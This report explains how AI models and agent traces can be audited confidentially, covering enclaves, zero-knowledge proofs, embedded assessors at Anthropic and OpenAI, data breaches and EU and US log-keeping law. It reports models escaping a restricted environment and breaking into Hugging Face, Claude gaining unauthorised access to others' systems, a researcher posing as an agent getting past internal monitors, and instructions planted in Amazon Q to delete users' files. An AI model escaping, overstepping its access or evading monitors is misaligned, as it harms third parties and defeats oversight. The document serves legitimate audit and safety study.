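Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before and covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would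 be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined provided PySyft, its software for submitting and approving code.

Trask, Messing and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights (the numbers that define the model) and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code, and they agree to work together.
2. One party starts and pays for the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other special powers.
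3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model or the test to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any secret passages hidden.
6. Each party reviews the visible part of the other's code. A separate tool checks that the hidden passages use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both parties then approve the run.
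7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in their protected modes. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses to its prompts, and its staff graded them.

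The pilot did not fully follow the design. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini depends on Google's own software components, and that replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work. The check in step 6 therefore couldn't cover all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Google publishes the expected measurements and the source code for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild identical files because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

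These exceptions matter because enclaves are supposed to protect a customer unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against that customer. Here the cloud provider was also the company under test. It supplied code that outsiders could not fully inspect, and it ran the service that confirmed what the enclave was running. The arrangement still gives good protection against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in a log that Google later uses for training, but it gives less assurance that the prompts would be safe from a developer determined to read them. Using a separate cloud provider and an independent verification service would remove two of the three exceptions.

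The pilot was nevertheless a large advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes that trial. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test, so a failure of the protection would not have exposed any secrets. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the material and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

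Human coordination was still the main bottleneck in 2026, because the organisations needed legal agreements and code reviews. Standard contracts and pre-approved test software could shorten both. CAISI may help. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), CAISI and OpenMined agreed in March 2026 to research confidential evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards. Larger models would bring a new technical problem, because they run on many GPUs at once, and the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model.

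### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs or relying on trustworthy hardware. The party that runs the model, called the prover, first publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint that prevents the prover from changing them later. The prover then expresses every step of the model's calculation as an equation and proves that all the equations hold.

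Much of the work is proving that enormous sums are correct, since multiplying matrices means adding up many products. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method, called sumcheck. Suppose the prover has committed to four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. Call them f(0,0), f(0,1), f(1,0) and f(1,1), and extend f to other inputs along straight lines. The first two numbers add up to 8 and the last two to 9, so the prover sends the formula g(x) = 8 + x. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 17 and picks a random x, say 4. The prover must now show that f(4,0) + f(4,1) = 12. A second round reduces this to one value of f, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

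A prover who claimed that the sum was 18 would have to send a false formula. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a random x from a huge range would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds. Checking is fast, but the prover still has to process all the numbers.

Proving used to be extremely slow. Sanjaya and colleagues measured an earlier system, zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from GPT-2, about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the same machine took to generate them. They sped up the proofs by as much as 6.84 times by splitting them into parts that can run in parallel. Xia and colleagues report that another system needs almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

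The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. If each of the payments company's 20,000 sessions fitted into 4,096 tokens, one GPU could prove that such a model had graded them all in about three weeks, for about $1,300. The proofs would fill almost 3 terabytes. Real coding sessions are often much longer, and proving 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds.

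Cost is thus no longer the main obstacle to a modest audit, but Sable has other limitations. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. They show that the model produced a given reply to a given prompt, so an auditor would need to see the prompts, which in this example contain the sessions. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model. Sable also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that results are exactly repeatable. The modified model's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. The proof would describe the client's real grader only if the client used the modified version in practice.

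Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters. He also reports that it proves passages of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds per passage. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test.

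Some proofs cover a model's score instead of a single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor. For a 512-token sample, proving the parts of the calculation that the method covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. *"Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything"* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for small models that work on tables, such as those that banks use to score loan applications. It recommends these proofs for audits of single decisions that someone may need to check months later.

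Faster checks provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only those along one path through the network. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof took 388 seconds. Checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network, so an auditor would have to repeat the check to be confident.

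For most audits, an enclave is more practical than a proof. It adds a few per cent to the running time instead of multiplying it by 40 or more, and it can keep both the model and the traces secret. Proofs make more sense if the parties can't agree on a chip maker to trust.

### Right code, wrong inputs

An enclave report or a cryptographic proof can establish that stated code ran on stated inputs, but not that the inputs were complete or the test was sound. If the payments company loads only 19,600 of its 20,000 sessions into an enclave, the enclave will sign a wrong failure rate even though it ran the code correctly.

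| Problem | What an enclave or proof contributes | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions never logged | Nothing | A comparison with an outside list |
| Log edited later | Confirms that the inputs match hashes the auditor already holds | Regular delivery of those hashes |
| Different model or settings tested | Identifies the model and settings in the test | Evidence that the client uses the same ones every day |
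| Grader changed | Identifies the grader | Its error rates on labelled sessions |
| Questions seen in advance | An enclave keeps new questions secret during the test | Questions that no model has processed before |
| Poor test or weak grader | Nothing | Planted failures and human review |

The third row describes a gap in the Gemini pilot. None of the seven steps confirms that the weights in the enclave are those of the model Google's customers use. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by also serving the model to customers from an enclave, but the developer then has to run its whole service in enclaves.

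A signed report covers only one run, so it doesn't stop a client from running the program repeatedly and choosing the best result. The enclave can prevent this by encrypting its result so only the auditor can read it. But the client has its own copy of the traces and can grade them beforehand, so it could still work out which sessions to leave out.

The payments company and its auditor could combine these methods. Each evening, the company would send the auditor the newest hash of its session log. At the end of the year, an enclave would confirm that the traces match those hashes, run the agreed grader and send the failure rate to the auditor in a signed report. The auditor would compare the number of sessions with the model provider's records and look for the failures it had planted during the year. The company could still hide an agent that ran on an unlogged machine and used a different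 model provider, because the auditor would have no outside record of that agent.

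## Auditors who work inside the client's premises

In an embedded assessment, auditors can talk to employees as well as read the traces, and employees know many things that no log records. If two auditors spent two weeks in the payments company's office, for example, someone might mention the unlogged agent over lunch.

The auditors and the company first agree on what the audit will cover and how long it will last. The company lends the auditors laptops, a locked room, and accounts that can read the session logs, the grader's settings and past incident reports but can't change or export anything. The auditors choose which sessions to read, check some of the grader's scores by hand, and interview the engineers who set the thresholds. Their notes stay on the company's laptops until someone has checked them for passwords and customers' details. The company then reads a draft of the report to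 correct mistakes and ask the auditors to remove secrets before the insurer sees it.

These precautions protect the company's data, but they also let it influence the result. The company sets up the accounts, knows whom the auditors have talked to, and reads the report first. An insurer should therefore ask who made the final decision when the auditors wanted more access or the company wanted a passage removed.

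### The bank-inspection precedent

Bank supervisors have long worked this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by GovAI researchers, describes on-site inspections by the European Central Bank. The inspected bank has to provide secured offices with individual workstations in a lockable room, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. Each inspection's scope, timeline and resources are fixed in advance. Outside experts on the team sign individual confidentiality agreements.

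Other fields also let outsiders see secrets, with restrictions. In US patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on its secured computers, where they can't take copies and someone logs every inspection. States can reject individual international nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

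When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators such as METR, he cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't turn away the European Central Bank or pick a different supervisor, whereas AI developers have so far chosen their own assessors and invited them in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues in response to the pledge that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A law could partly change this. Illinois will require the largest developers to have a third party audit their compliance with its new AI law every year, but the developers will still hire the auditor.

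### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 testing part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown gaps, at least one of which would have been very hard to see from outside. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving agent, got past the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, presumably because monitors have access to much of a model's planning.

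The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a restricted environment during internal testing. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. Being on site made it easier to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to request a more complete set of transcripts.

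But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Without the model, they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again or find out what might have stopped it. The team was also far too small to analyze all the material itself, so it delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Preparing for an outside review can expose problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed.

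Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as severe as the first four. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 60 years to read the 9.2 million. Embedded assessors can follow up whatever looks odd, but at this scale they also have to rely on samples and AI graders, which introduce errors.

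### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic began a more ambitious arrangement with METR in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have.

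METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one. It could therefore remove a lot by reading "commercially sensitive" broadly. Other evaluators, such as the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

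### How withheld evidence changed a judgement

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why outsiders want to see unpublished material. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report.

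The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They placed much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion as METR for a worse reason. The reason matters because limited capability stops being reassuring once Anthropic trains a more capable model, and the company would then depend on the monitoring that METR had come to trust less.

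Jurkovic and colleagues learned this just by reading a fuller document, without working in Anthropic's offices. The company had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

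A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR disagrees with Anthropic on an important point, because it thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The published assessment omits much of the evidence behind METR's view of Anthropic's research.

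So METR's conclusions became better informed as its access grew, but readers had to take more of them on trust. METR's record offers some reassurance, because it has criticised Anthropic in public and Anthropic has tolerated the criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and question framing. Nobody has yet seen how either organisation would act if a finding threatened to stop the release of a valuable model.

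### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Later that month, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to allow time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

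Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Staff on site for six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
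| Question | How well do OpenAI's internal tests measure behaviour such as deception? | Do models try to undermine the controls on them, and would anyone detect the reasoning behind it? |
| Material | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many old transcripts, safety documents | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers |
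| Public result | One report, on released models only | Two reports |

OpenAI decides how much Transluce can see. Transluce can request more access as the work proceeds, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and provides the devices and workspace, but it doesn't pay Transluce. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

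Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and may ask for cuts to protect intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know whether the missing evidence was strong.

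Transluce faces a more serious restriction because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Internal models caused the Hugging Face break-in, so the public report will leave out results about the kind of model that made embedded assessment seem urgent. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, which helps if its members act on them.

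Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI's staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's careless remark published, but it also means that an employee's warning about a problem might never reach the public unless Apollo finds a document or a test that supports it.

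An employee might not give the warning at all, because people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to criticise their employer through a channel that it monitors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the risks of letting AI companies do so.

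Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to host them, but thinks Altman's promise has not been met.

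METR's part of the programme starts with OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, which seems better than having the company choose the tests. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

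Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will examine the insides of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is outside help with OpenAI's self-monitoring, and a third party shouldn't treat it as assurance.

### The case for access and what it costs

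Outside testers used to examine mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures. Testers cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model, or how its staff respond to alerts, by sending questions to the finished model.

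Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site access is more secure. To give remote evaluators deep access, a developer has to send sensitive material or login credentials over the internet, whereas in its own building it can use supervised rooms and company devices. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. If METR's staff read Anthropic's secrets only on Anthropic's laptops, a break-in at METR would expose much less.

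The arguments about security and procedures apply equally to a company that only uses AI. An auditor at the payments company could see whether anyone reads the alerts. But the company is less likely to need six people for four months. If its logs are complete and an outside record confirms this, two auditors could probably answer most of an insurer's questions in a couple of weeks.

Auditors working on site learn more than the agreed scope covers. They overhear conversations, see screens and pick up how engineers approach a problem, and they can't be made to forget this when they leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend seating them away from unrelated work and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. They also point out that these auditors may pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly. A court can also order auditors to hand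 over records they hold.

Qualified evaluators are scarce. METR, for example, assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded work may draw evaluators away from research and from testing models before release. METR recently secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should help it hire. Even so, a few organisations that share methods and colleagues are likely to share blind spots. The shortage may also limit how many developers can host embedded evaluators.

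Embedded assessors depend on their host for nearly everything, including accounts, computing power and introductions to staff. The host can log which files they open, and Charnock and colleagues recommend such logging to protect against leaks. But the host can also tell from these logs what the assessors suspect. A company that monitors itself has no reason to exploit this, but one that wants a good report could fix or hide a problem before the assessors reach it. Unannounced visits, which Charnock and colleagues list as an option, would make this harder.

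Some protections for developers could undermine the assessments. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. Suppose ten developers host assessments and the four with the worst results withdraw. The public would see six good reports and might conclude that the industry was doing well. At a minimum, the agreement should let assessors announce that they started an assessment and that the developer ended it.

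Charnock and colleagues recommend stricter terms, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want developers to give assessors reasons for refusing any request for information, and to publish which of the assessors' recommendations they will adopt. They also want assessors to take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody acts on them. These measures would make refusals and ignored warnings easier to notice, although the public still couldn't examine the redacted evidence.

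### Evaluators that also sell software

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, asks developers to host several independent evaluators with different expertise, let them publish their methods and findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed it, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, both in a personal capacity.

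OpenAI's November terms fall short of this in at least two ways. The letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's list of approved contacts. The letter also accepts only time-limited redactions for purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property, while OpenAI's terms ban publishing any results about internal models.

The letter's condition on independence is also demanding. Evaluators shouldn't belong to an AI developer, accept payment that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the developer they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by criticising Anthropic, but it could lose its access.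 Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

Apollo is a harder case because it sells Watcher, the monitoring software described earlier. If OpenAI bought Watcher for its engineers, Apollo would be assessing a customer, and a large contract would clearly break the condition. Even without a sale, OpenAI is a possible future customer. Apollo also buys from the companies it might assess, since its hosted version of Watcher uses OpenAI and Anthropic models for grading. The letter doesn't define "significant", so an outsider would need to know how much the companies pay each other.

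The subject of the assessment adds to the problem, because Apollo is judging whether OpenAI would detect misbehaving models, and its own monitoring software, Watcher, is designed to detect misbehaving agents. A harsh report could make companies more interested in buying such software, while a favorable one could help Apollo win OpenAI's business. These incentives conflict, and their existence doesn't show that Apollo's staff would let them affect the findings. Apollo's experience with Watcher is also a good reason to choose it, because few outsiders know as much about how such monitors fail.

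Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest. But if the company itself earns money from the organisation, it can't recuse everyone. Publishing the size of any contracts and keeping the sales team away from the assessors would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

The conflict would be much more direct for the payments company if it used Watcher and its insurer hired Apollo as the auditor, because Apollo would be checking its own grader. A finding that the grader had missed half of the leaked passwords would damage Apollo's product as well as the payments company's reputation. The insurer should hire a different auditor, and Apollo could still help by explaining how Watcher works and handing over its test results.

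## Breaches, retention duties and court orders

The auditor, the vendor and the client can each lose the client's records to an attacker or have to hand them to a court, even if they are honest and careful. The arrangement determines how many clients one break-in affects, which laws apply to the records, and who can receive a court order for them.

### How each arrangement fails under attack

A breach of a central store can expose many clients at once. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analyses how people use its customers' websites and apps. Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*, Mixpanel said the attack affected a limited number of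 them.

OpenAI was one of the Mixpanel customers whose data was stolen. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker exported data that may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker got no prompts, model outputs, passwords or keys. Most of the people affected used OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models. OpenAI could not check for itself whose details had leaked until it received a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, 16 days after Mixpanel noticed the intrusion. It has since stopped using Mixpanel.

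The damage was limited because Mixpanel held analytics rather than traces. A similar theft from a vendor that stores full coding sessions could have exposed database passwords from many companies. But the case shows that telemetry can expose a client even if it keeps all its traces on its own machines.

Software that runs on each client's machines avoids the shared store, but the clients still share a supplier. In July 2025, an attacker got malicious instructions into a release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers add to their code editors. The instructions were for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had been installed more than 900,000 times, though not every installation would have had the bad version. Amazon reported that a syntax error kept the code from working and that it changed no customer's systems.

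In 2020, attackers hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government later said that the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Monitoring software is an attractive target because many organisations use it and it has broad access in each. A self-hosted monitor of coding agents would be a similarly attractive target, since it reads every session. A client can wait a few days before installing each update so that others can discover a bad one first, but the delay also leaves known security holes open for longer.

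The safety of a local log store depends on its owner's security. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that owners with more expertise and care can fail too.

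These cases don't show which arrangement fails most often, because nobody counts the stores that stay safe. But even if each client's risk is the same under both arrangements, central storage makes it more likely that a breach affects every client at once. Suppose forty clients each have their own store, and each store has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one store is breached, but practically no chance that all forty are. If the clients instead keep their only copies in one central store with the same 2% risk, there is a 2% chance that all forty lose their traces at once.

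A vendor may well have better security than its clients, though it is also a more valuable target. But clients that send traces out usually keep a copy as well, and in this example a client with two copies has a breach risk of almost 4%. Even an extremely secure vendor can't bring that risk below the 2% from the client's own store, unless the vendor's monitoring helps prevent break-ins.

Auditors who work on the client's premises add user accounts to its systems rather than creating more copies of its records. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluators. Accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists are the three that apply directly to evaluation records. The obvious precautions are to give auditors access only to what they need and to close their accounts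 when the work ends. The paper also rates how severe each risk is for each kind of access. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measured rates, since the work is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

Enclaves can protect traces while a grader is reading them, but not the copies in ordinary storage. Deleting traces early prevents later theft in every arrangement, but the law sometimes requires organisations to keep records.

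### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that controls safety in certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks, follow performance after release and monitor everyday operation.

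Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, outputs or tool calls, so a log could comply and still contain much less than a full trace.

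Two further articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the "provider", the organisation that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes this as a shared obligation.

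If the payments company sends its logs to a vendor but can retrieve or delete them at any time, it probably still controls them and so still has a duty to keep them. It should also check how long its tools keep logs by default. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, keeps local transcripts for 30 days, which would be far too short if a deployer of a high-risk system relied on them as its only logs.

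None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

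An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk. But Annex III includes software for monitoring and evaluating workers, so if the payments company used its grader's scores to judge its engineers' performance, the monitoring system itself might be high-risk. The company would then have to tell the engineers and their representatives before using it.

Once the duties apply, providers will have to give authorities access to any logs under the providers' control in response to a reasoned request (*Article 21*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The July amendment also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, stronger powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

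For those systems, the AI Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies and record staff's answers to questions. Keeping traces on the company's own machines therefore offers little protection against an inspection. The AI Office can also order the company to retain documents and can appoint independent auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection may have to pay a daily penalty until it complies. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable powers.

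### Personal data, vendors and borders

The refund session contains a customer's name and email address, so if the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the company's handling of that customer's data, it also covers the trace. The regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data deleted, with exceptions, including for some legal duties and legal claims.

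The AI Act sets a six-month minimum but lets other laws change it, and specifically mentions data-protection law. A client can usually satisfy both laws by keeping the event log longer than the content. For example, it could keep the time of each action, the tool used and the grader's score for six months, and delete prompts and tool outputs after 30 days. If it also kept a hash of each deleted trace, it could later show that a surviving copy was genuine. But an external auditor who arrives in the third month couldn't read sessions more than 30 days old, so the client should agree on a sample to keep for longer.

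When a client sends traces to a vendor, the client is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and a vendor that only follows the client's instructions is a "processor". The two need a contract that covers confidentiality, security, the use of subcontractors, and the return or deletion of the data when the work ends. The client must also be able to check that the vendor complies. A company that only supplies software for the client to run, and never has access to the data, generally isn't a processor. It may become one if its support staff log in to fix a fault and see a trace.

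A vendor that uses traces for its own purposes, such as improving its product, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Apollo's standard terms for Watcher allow such use by default, so a client with European customers should read the terms of its plan closely. An external auditor may also be a controller if it decides for itself which sessions to examine and why. On-site review reduces the number of copies but does not remove the auditor's legal duties, because reading personal data counts as processing it even if the auditor takes nothing away.

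Personal data also needs a legal basis to leave the European Economic Area. This can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract terms that the parties sign after checking that local law doesn't undermine them. Remote access also counts as a transfer, so an engineer in California who opens a trace stored in Frankfurt can trigger these rules.

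One upload to the hosted version of Watcher can involve several countries. Storage in London is straightforward because the Commission has accepted British law as adequate. But if OpenAI and Anthropic process the grading excerpts in the United States, that transfer needs its own basis. Self-hosting in Frankfurt removes the transfer to London, but any transfer to the United States remains unless the client also uses a grading model that runs in Europe.

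Totals can fall outside most of these rules, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. A failure rate for 5,000 engineers is almost certainly anonymous. But a total without names may not be anonymous if subtracting it from another total reveals the contractor's only session.

### State laws on incidents and audits

Three US states now regulate the developers of the most capable models. These laws don't cover a company that only uses AI, such as the payments company.

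| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |

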